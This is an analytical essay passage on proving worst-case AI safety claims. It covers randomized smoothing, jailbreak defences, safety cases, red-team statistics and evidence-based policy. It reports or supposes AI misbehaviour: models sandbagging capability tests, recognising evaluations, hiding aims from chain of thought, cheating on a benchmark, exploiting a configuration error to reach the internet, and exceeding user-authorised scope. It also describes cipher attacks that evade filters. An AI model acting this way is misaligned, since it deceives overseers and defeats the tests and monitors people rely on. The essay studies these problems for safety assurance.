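Suppose the line makes the model certain that it is in a test, so v, the rate when the model recognises the test, is 7%. If the model would have recognised the test in half the runs without the line, then u, the rate when it doesn't recognise the test, is 61%, almost twice the measured 34%. This calculation assumes that the line affects the model only by making it aware of the test, but the line might also remind it to behave.

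Results are harder to interpret when telling a model about the test doesn't change its behaviour. Fable 5.1 kept cheating after peralice told it about the benchmark, so knowing about the test probably didn't affect its cheating. But if a model behaves perfectly whether or not it is told, it may be sound, or it may have recognised the test every time. Telling it can't separate these explanations, so testers have to make it less aware of being tested. Anthropic tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing its internal representations of being tested, and some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common, according to a review of the system card, *Claude Opus 4.6*.

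For the newer Mythos 5.2, cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on behaviour. The complaint is fair, because readers can't work out from an awareness rate alone how far to discount the results.

### Arguing from inability

A developer can avoid the question of a model's intentions by showing that the model is unable to scheme successfully, for example because it can't tell tests from real use or can't underperform convincingly. Anthropic relies partly on such an argument. It tests how well its models can carry out unwanted actions at low rates or stealthily, and says that if a model became too good at this, the company could no longer trust its behavioural evidence about alignment. An inability argument can also strengthen ordinary tests, because g can't be higher than the chance that a scheming model can recognise the whole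 test programme.

The main weakness of inability claims is that developers test them by measuring ability, and a model might sandbag on those tests. Training the model on a correct answer, as in AISI's exercise, may partly address this, but Taylor and colleagues tried it only on questions with clear right answers. It would be harder to write a correct demonstration of an open-ended skill such as planning a long deception. A very weak model is less of a worry, because sandbagging convincingly takes skill. If abilities improve gradually, developers should also see clumsy attempts at sandbagging before convincing ones, but they can't count on this if abilities jump from one model to the next.

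Inability arguments also stop holding as models improve. Opus 5 can already tell AISI's simulations from real records with 95% accuracy when asked, so an inability argument no longer works for that task. In its 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe. It plans to keep making tests more realistic while maintaining parallel lines of argument, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

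## Proofs and evidence about how a model works

A model can pass many tests and still fail on an input that nobody tried, so a claim about every input needs an argument that also covers the untested ones. Researchers can sometimes prove that a whole set of inputs is safe after measuring the model on a few of them. They can also examine the model's internal computation, because the same weights produce its behaviour on tested and untested inputs.

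### Certifying an image classifier with noise

The best-known guarantee of this kind is for programs that label images. An attacker can usually make such a program mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. Researchers proposed many defences, but stronger attacks broke many of them. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a guarantee that holds against every change to the pixels up to a certain size.

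In randomized smoothing, the program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability of the most common label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. No change to the image smaller than R can then alter the label, where

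R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Suppose σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01. The two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.326 and −2.326, so

R = 0.25 × 4.652 ≈ 1.16

The size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixels, where black is 0 and white is 1. A change of size 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or shift 1,000 pixels by 8 levels out of 255 each.

The guarantee holds because changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share of copies with the original label can't fall far. When there are only two labels, the lowest it can fall is

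Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − |δ|/σ)

In the example, this reaches one half when δ has a size of 1.16, and for any larger δ the prediction could change to the other label. Cohen and colleagues also proved that pA and pB alone are not enough to certify a larger radius.

In this rare case, an average supports a worst-case claim. The probability pA is a mean over random noise. Researchers can estimate it by sampling, and the theorem limits how fast it can change from one image to its neighbours. No such limit is known for a language model's elicitation probability, which can jump when someone paraphrases the request.

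Because pA is an estimate, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and kept that chance to at most 0.1%. Even if all 100,000 copies received the same label, the certified radius would be only about 3.8σ, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. They tested the method on 500 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories.

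| Size of change | Correct label, certified against changes of this size | Correct label, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise protects against larger changes but makes the photographs harder to recognise. The percentages are averages over photographs, so the method may be unable to certify anything for a new photograph. An attacker can also rotate a picture, which changes far more pixels than the certificate allows while leaving the subject obvious to a person.

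### Guarantees for language models

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) proposes removing random parts of the prompt, since researchers can't add a little Gaussian noise to a word. An earlier method, SmoothLLM, makes N copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. Some automated jailbreaks add a string of near-gibberish to a request, and the string may stop working when a few of its characters change.

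Let α be the probability that an altered copy does not produce a harmful answer. The probability that at least half the copies are safe is

Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N−t), for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) contains the proof. With ten copies and an α of 80%, the defence works 99.4% of the time.

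The formula is sound, but α is hard to determine. SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that an attack always fails once k or more of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because the success rates of real attacks decline gradually as more characters change. It therefore assumes only that an altered attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε.

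Suppose at least k characters of the attack are changed in 80% of the copies. If the attack always fails on those copies, α is at least 80% and the defence works at least 99.4% of the time. If the attack succeeds on half of them, α could be as low as 40%, and the guarantee drops to 37%.

The new assumption is more realistic, but researchers have to estimate ε by running known attacks. The certificate then covers only attacks at least as fragile as those they measured. A persuasive request in plain English is still readable with several typos, and an attacker who knew about the defence would probably use such a request.

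*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) extends the theory to smoothing defences in general. The defence it proposes needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works on closed commercial models. The paper also describes the defence as effective against adaptive attacks, but that finding is experimental, and attackers with other methods may do better.

Small edits to a prompt are also a poor match for what a developer wants to rule out. A slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning. Attackers can also rewrite the whole prompt. The set of prompts within ten characters of a given one is easy to define, but it leaves out most ways of asking for the same thing.

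### Proofs that use an explanation of the model

The simplest way to prove a claim about every input is to run the model on all of them. Suppose a small model reads four numbers, each with 64 possible values, and has to return the largest. It has about 16.8 million possible inputs, which a computer can check. But a 100-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^470 possible versions, too many to check.

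Researchers who understand how a model does a task may be able to prove that it succeeds on large groups of inputs at once. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tried this on very small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) that were trained to return the largest of several numbers. The researchers wrote programs that use an explanation of the model to calculate a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to grade explanations, since a faithful one gives a higher minimum and a shorter proof. If the explanation is bad, the guarantee is weaker but still true.

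The researchers call the main obstacle "compounding structureless errors". No explanation accounts for every detail of the weights, and a worst-case proof has to assume that all the unexplained details push towards the wrong answer, though many of them probably cancel out in practice. A larger model has more unexplained details, so the guaranteed minimum could become too low to be useful. The researchers suggest replacing worst-case reasoning with estimates for typical cases, which might scale better but would no longer cover every input.

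Even a perfect proof of this kind may support only an average claim. A proven accuracy of 99.99% is compatible with Model B, which always fails on one request in 10,000. To rule out Model B, researchers would have to prove an accuracy of 100%, or prove that the model never produces a particular output.

Leading teams are also giving less priority to the detailed understanding that such proofs need. Anthropic's team describes moving from a long-term effort to understand models fully to work that could help safety immediately or within 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

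### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a broader programme for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. Each guarantee has three components. A world model describes how the system can affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines what must not happen, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For a robot in a chemistry laboratory, the world model might describe every reaction the robot can start, and the specification might forbid releasing toxic gas.

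The world model should include all future effects that matter to the specification, but it doesn't have to describe everything. Where feasible, it should overestimate the danger. The proposal's strength is that it requires an argument about consequences, which a proof about small changes to a prompt doesn't include.

One criticism of verification is that it has a limit that more computing power can't remove. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that for any fixed verifier, some cases obey the rules but are too complex for the verifier to certify. It measures a case's complexity by the length of the shortest program that could produce it.

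The theorem does not rule out the proposal, because a verifier can reject every system it cannot prove safe. It will reject some safe systems but approve no unsafe ones. Randomized smoothing works similarly when it declines to certify an image. How much this limits the proposal depends on how many useful systems are simple enough to certify, which the theorem does not settle.

I think specifying harm is the more serious difficulty, above all when people are part of the system. [REMOVED]

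## What a worst-case safety claim should have to show

Trials, benchmarks, red teams and proofs each support only part of a worst-case claim. A developer who wants others to rely on such a claim has to combine them in an argument that outsiders can check. Recent proposals largely agree on what the argument should contain, but not on who should check it.

### Safety cases and codes of evidence

A safety case has to show that a system's risk is acceptable, not that it is zero, so someone has to decide how much risk to accept. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, ask that the system be "acceptably safe", and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk.

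*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. Suppose a developer claims that a model can't help a novice make a certain toxin, and offers as evidence that the model failed 300 questions about it. The argument is that a model able to help would have answered some correctly, and that this one wasn't failing on purpose. Critics can accept the test results and still reject the argument.

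Lee and colleagues explain why the format is harder to use for AI than for aircraft or nuclear plants. Engineers build an aircraft to a detailed specification and can list most of the ways it might fail, whereas AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. If a company builds on another firm's model, that model may also change without notice. Developers often lack a fixed standard of safety, so they argue that a system is no worse than an existing one, which may never have been certified itself. Risk can build up over a series of such comparisons. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the tenth could be about 2.6 times as risky as the original.

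Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for safety research, with requirements that grow with the stakes. Researchers with an early idea need only label their conjectures, disclose conflicts of interest and list their uncertainties. A claim used to justify releasing a model must meet all eight, including an independent attempt to replicate or break the result. In Navaie's pilot sample of ten papers, nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent check of its central claim.

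Companies have begun to write their own rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, would require structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) could continue. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation will be difficult. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that a colleague must write a dissenting report looking for flaws in the argument, and the training team must answer it. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

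Official rules focus more on release. In May, OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to models the company has released and to some internal uses where a model might get around oversight. Navaie finds that European rules already call for documentation, adversarial testing and monitoring after release, but argues that a company could follow them fully and still score poorly on the eight principles. Navaie's comparison cites articles of the AI Act instead of the code's measures, so it is weak evidence of what the code leaves out.

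All these proposals call for documented evidence and for testing or review that looks for flaws. They differ mainly in who does the checking. Lee and colleagues assign this to government bodies or accredited third parties, and Navaie to a separate research team or outside red team. OpenAI relies mainly on its own staff and executives, though auditors would get enough access to verify the case. Executives who want a training run to finish are a weaker check than outsiders, even with a veto.

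The proposals and Kaur's work on red teaming together suggest a standard with six requirements. A developer should state the claim precisely, match evidence to each part of it, show that the tests find known faults, report how hard the testers searched, name the findings that would defeat the claim, and set conditions for withdrawing it.

### Stating the claim

Suppose a developer wants to claim that no outsider with 200 hours of skilled effort obtains X, a complete and correct set of instructions for a dangerous laboratory procedure. This wording is too vague to test. It has no date and makes no allowance for luck, and "skilled" could describe a biology student or a professional hacker. A testable version would be:

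*No person or team with 200 hours of work, the skills of a professional red-teamer, $5,000 of computing and ordinary paid accounts has more than a 5% chance of obtaining X from the service as it ran on 1 March.*

"The service" includes the filters as well as the model, because an outsider has to get past both. The claim needs a limit on the attacker's computing power because attackers can use AI models to search for jailbreaks. The claim doesn't cover attacks by employees or by anyone who steals the model's weights, so the developer needs separate claims about those.

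The 5% limit applies to each attacker. If 50 attackers work independently and each has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

To keep that figure below 10%, the developer would have to lower the limit for each attacker to about 0.2%. A reader who saw only "5%" could easily mistake it for the total risk.

### Matching evidence to the claim

The table shows what four kinds of evidence could contribute, assuming that the benchmark and the red team found no failures.

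| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial | How much the service improves people's laboratory results | Whether the best attack works |
| Benchmark of 600 independent prompts | The failure rate on similar prompts is probably below 0.5% | Prompts that attackers write themselves |
| Ten red-team campaigns of 200 hours | Similar teams probably succeed less than 26% of the time | Better teams and new techniques |
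| Evidence about the model's internal workings | Whether the model has the knowledge that X requires | Knowledge that attackers supply |

A trial like Active Site's doesn't test the 5% limit, because its participants are not skilled attackers. But it can show that the developer has defined X too narrowly. If participants do much better with the service than with the internet alone, even though none of them obtains X, then partial help is dangerous too.

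The benchmark is a cheap first screen, since one reproducible failure would save the cost of hiring red teams. A clean result is only weak support for a worst-case claim. An attacker who sends five prompts an hour for 200 hours sends 1,000. If each has a 0.5% chance of producing X, the chance that at least one does is 99.3%. Even for an attacker who sends prompts blindly, the developer would need about 58,000 test prompts without X to support the 5% limit.

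Red-team campaigns test the claim most directly. If ten independent teams all fail, the calculation behind the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 26% on the success rate of such teams. Lowering the bound to 5% requires 59 teams to all fail, which takes 11,800 hours of work at 200 hours per team. At an assumed $150 an hour, that would cost about $1.8 million, slightly less than the Active Site trial. A large developer can afford this, but the bound is still an average over teams like those it hired, so the developer has to argue that few outsiders within the budget are better.

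Internal evidence can cover attacks that nobody has tried. Suppose the developer kept the crucial facts about X out of the training data, and specialists then failed to draw them out by training the model further. A jailbreak can't release knowledge the model doesn't have. But an attacker might paste the missing facts into the prompt, or the model might work them out from general chemistry. The developer could test the first possibility by giving some red teams the relevant scientific papers.

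### Finding known faults and reporting the search

The developer should also have the red teams attack a positive control, such as an older version of the service from which experts get X after about 100 hours on average. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, about 86% of equally skilled teams should get X from it within 200 hours. If only two in ten do, the teams are probably less capable than the attackers in the claim.

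Blinding the teams, as medical trials do with participants, would improve this test. Teams that know which system is the control may work harder on it because they expect to succeed, so the developer should hide which is which and randomize the order.

The other methods need controls too. Testers can insert correct copies of X into the benchmark results to see whether the judge flags them. Researchers who look for knowledge inside the model can first try their tools on a copy trained to know X. In a trial, one group could receive an expert's written instructions for a harmless equivalent of the procedure. If that group does no better than the others, the trial is too short or too small to detect the effect of X.

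Navaie's standard for red teaming requires testers to describe the attackers explicitly, design the tests systematically, and report both successful and failed attacks. Leaving out the successful ones can make a safety claim look much stronger than it is. Suppose 12 teams each run a campaign against the service and two obtain X. The developer blocks both attacks and announces that ten campaigns failed. The true result is two successes in 12, which is compatible with a success rate as high as 48%. The ten failed campaigns also tested the old version of the service, so the repaired version needs new campaigns.

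Developers have a good reason not to publish everything, since a full report on a successful jailbreak would help attackers. Navaie's code allows them to redact details, delay publication, or show sensitive material only to vetted outsiders. Drug companies similarly publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not how to make the drug. But the hours worked, the number of teams and the number of successes would help attackers very little, so developers have no comparable reason to withhold them.

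### When agreement between methods counts

A developer with four kinds of favourable evidence will want to argue that the four support one another. In *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017) explain when that is justified. They define triangulation as strengthening a causal conclusion by combining approaches whose main sources of bias are different and largely unrelated.

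Suppose researchers suspect that a chemical in the blood causes heart disease. An ordinary observational study may be misleading because people with high levels also smoke more. A study of people who inherited high levels largely avoids that problem, but it can be wrong if the relevant genes are more common in an ethnic group that has more heart disease for other reasons. If both studies give the same answer, either that answer is roughly right or two unrelated errors happen to match.

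Lawlor and colleagues say that analysing one dataset with several statistical methods doesn't count as triangulation, because the analyses all share the same measurement errors and unmeasured confounders. The approaches being compared must also address the same question and allow for differences in the timing and length of exposure. For AI, this means testing the same version of the system against the same kind of attacker. A trial with novices and a red-team exercise with experts can both give reassuring results without confirming each other.

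Ideally, the expected biases also run in opposite directions. Hired testers may be less motivated than real attackers, which makes a system look safer than it is. The developer can offset this by telling them how the filters work and not banning their accounts. If the testers still can't break the system, the result is more convincing than a failure under ordinary conditions. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends choosing complementary approaches before the research begins, and developers can do the same when they plan their tests.

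Agreement can also come from a shared mistake in the data. *Triangulation in biomedical research* gives the example of a data source that misclassifies outcomes and so biases several methods in the same direction. AI testers run this risk when the same judge model scores the benchmark, the estimates of rare failures and the red team's transcripts. If the judge can't recognise X when it appears as computer code, all three methods may miss it.

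Even a small amount of shared error can greatly weaken the evidence from combining several methods. Suppose three methods each miss a dangerous fault 20% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If their misses are independent, all three miss the fault 0.8% of the time, so three clean results are 125 times as likely from a sound system as from a faulty one. If half of each method's misses instead have a common cause, which makes all three miss the fault 10% of the time, three clean results are only about 10 times as likely from a sound system. Adding a fourth method of the same quality would raise the ratio to 625 if the misses were independent, but with the common cause it would stay just below 10.

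A scheming model could be that common cause. If it recognised the tests, it could refuse the benchmark's requests, resist the red team, give the trial's participants mediocre advice and keep its aims out of its chain of thought. The 1/g limit would then apply across different methods, as it does across repeated tests. The Indian Express reports that, under one of OpenAI's guidelines, the automated graders that score a model during training shouldn't see its chain of thought. This may help keep some evidence separate, because training with graders that see the chain of thought might teach the model to write innocent reasoning while still misbehaving. Monitors that read its reasoning would then miss the same faults as the graders.

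Attackers look for gaps that several safeguards share. Suppose three filters each independently let through 20% of attacks. Only 0.8% of attacks get past all three, but an attacker who tries 1,000 different ones is almost certain to find one that does. Some techniques may also defeat several safeguards at once. For example, if a model will read and write in a cipher, an attacker may get past the filters on both requests and answers.

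OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection, so that if one fails, the others can prevent harm, limit it or alert staff. This is sensible, provided that no single technique defeats them all. Red teams should therefore attack the complete service, because testing each layer separately won't show whether one technique can get past all of them.

### Defeating and withdrawing the claim

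Navaie wants researchers to publish a statement of the remaining risk, along with plausible findings that would prove it wrong. For the claim about X, the clearest such finding is an attack within the budget that works repeatedly, since the next attacker could copy it. A single success is harder to interpret, because at least one of 60 outsiders will probably succeed even if the 5% limit is correct. The developer therefore has to investigate how it happened.

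Other findings would remove the support for the claim without showing that it is false. The judge may turn out to miss harmful answers, or the red teams may fail against the positive control. New AI tools may let attackers do in 20 hours what used to take 200. Evidence that the model recognises red-team exercises would also weaken the case. OpenAI's training guidelines recommend tracking this and setting thresholds that block further progress.

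The developer should decide in advance what to do about each of these findings. For example, the claim could expire after six months or whenever the model or its filters change, and lapse immediately if someone reproduces a successful attack. The developer could then keep the model available but restrict questions about biology to verified researchers until new red teams have tested a repair.

OpenAI's rules for training have a similar structure. When staff find a problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security hole, they must reportedly activate a plan to pause every affected run. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), staff are also expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious security alert is false. This is a good rule because staff pause when they are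 uncertain, without having to prove danger first.

OpenAI has also stopped work on a much larger scale. On 20 September 2026, a model in training exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control system that can stop further model output in its research work within 35 seconds. The ability to stop a model quickly makes a withdrawal rule more credible, but it can't recall instructions that a public service has already given to an attacker.

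### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The claim at issue therefore concerned the model's own behaviour rather than an outsider's 200 hours of work.

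A few reproducible cases would refute a claim that a model always stays within its authority. But "did not reliably" implies that some failures are acceptable, since hardly any system follows every instruction. To judge the decision by the standard above, outsiders would need to know what failure rate OpenAI would accept, how many tests it ran, and whether those tests could detect a known fault.

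*Managing frontier AI risk* helps explain why this fault mattered. OpenAI relies heavily on isolation during training, when it is less certain of a model's behaviour. After release, a coding agent may work on a customer's computer, where safety depends more on the model staying within its limits. Releasing a model as a product can therefore make a fault unacceptable even if it was tolerable in an isolated research system.

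The company says it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. If it later wants to release a corrected model of this kind, testers will also need to try it in new situations, because engineers may have trained it on the ones where the old model failed.

### Whether anyone can meet the standard

Critics can reasonably object that no developer will meet this standard. Navaie aims only for claims that others can audit, not certificates of safety. An auditable claim may still be wrong, but outsiders can find out what it is based on and challenge it.

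A developer can also make a weaker claim. Ten failed campaigns are too few to support a 5% limit, but they support a limit of 26% for similar teams, and a regulator can decide whether that is good enough. If the developer can't support any useful limit, the regulator should know that before approving the release.

A more practical danger is that companies will learn to meet the documentation requirements with safety cases that can be long and well organised but still wrong. Navaie proposes random audits, public channels for corrections, and independent checks of claims chosen by lottery. These should make box-ticking riskier, though nobody has yet shown that the full code improves safety decisions.

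### Decisions still need averages

Another objection is that a worst-case claim can't settle whether to release a model. That decision depends on expected harm, which is an average. Suppose N attackers a year spend the full budget, each has at most a probability ε of obtaining X, having X raises an attacker's chance of causing a disaster by u, and the disaster would do damage H. If the attackers don't share what they find, then

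expected extra harm per year ≤ N × ε × u × H

With 20 attackers, a limit of 5% and a u of 1%, the expected extra harm is at most 1% of H each year. Ten campaigns support a limit of 26%, which raises that maximum to about 5% of H.

The objection is correct, and it means trials matter to the decision. Red teams provide evidence about ε, but u is the average effect of having X. A randomized trial could estimate u if researchers found suitable participants and a safe substitute for the procedure. If u is close to zero, because attackers can find X in a library or can't use it, a jailbreak adds little risk. Regulators also need averages to measure the benefits of releasing the model and the harm of refusing legitimate researchers.

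But an expected value can't replace the worst-case claim. If one attacker publishes a working jailbreak, ε rises towards 100% for everyone who reads it, and N may rise too. A calculation that uses last year's average success rate would miss both changes.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

A demanding standard can also delay action. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) worry about delays to regulation and describe politicians, researchers and investors who want strong evidence of risk before governments make major commitments. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, he called for an approach based on empirical evidence. Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote in 2024 that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before governments pursue "highly committal policy".

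Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased towards harms that are familiar and easy to measure. Companies also control much of that evidence. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. If governments wait for evidence before requiring disclosure, companies can delay regulation by disclosing less.

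Past success can also be falsely reassuring. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it. Even if the launches were independent and equally risky, nine successes would rule out only failure rates above about 28%.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's tactics. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, quotes a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". This history shows that companies can abuse such demands, but it doesn't show that every demand is an abuse. They also criticise Bommasani's group because five of its members had industry ties that the article didn't list. Readers should know about those ties, but the ties don't refute the group's argument.

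The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. Bommasani and colleagues set a high standard only for highly committal policies, and they also support incident reporting, red teaming and monitoring. Casper and colleagues' first aim is for regulators to help gather evidence, and they complain that Bommasani's group gives regulators no specific part in doing so.

Hiscott's distinction between process rules and substantive rules resolves much of the dispute. Process rules, such as requirements for nutrition labels on food, govern how companies work and what they must disclose. Substantive rules, such as bans on ingredients, limit what companies may sell. A government needs less evidence to require a report than to prohibit a product, because a mistaken reporting rule usually does less damage and the reports may show whether stronger action is needed.

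But process rules can be expensive. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing it covers, and 59 red-team campaigns could be too expensive for a small company. Requirements should therefore grow with the possible harm, as in Navaie's code. A developer of a weak model that plainly can't produce X shouldn't have to pay for 11,800 hours of attacks on it.

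Delaying a release also has drawbacks, since a useful model can't help anyone until it is released, and a cautious company may lose customers to a careless one. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed common standards partly for this reason, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Under these standards, companies would have to show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set level of ability.

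The proposal does not specify how it would be enforced, and outsiders would struggle to use its main measure of ability. OpenAI favours using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are difficult to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published scores for its own models, but outsiders cannot verify them because the company calculated them with internal code.
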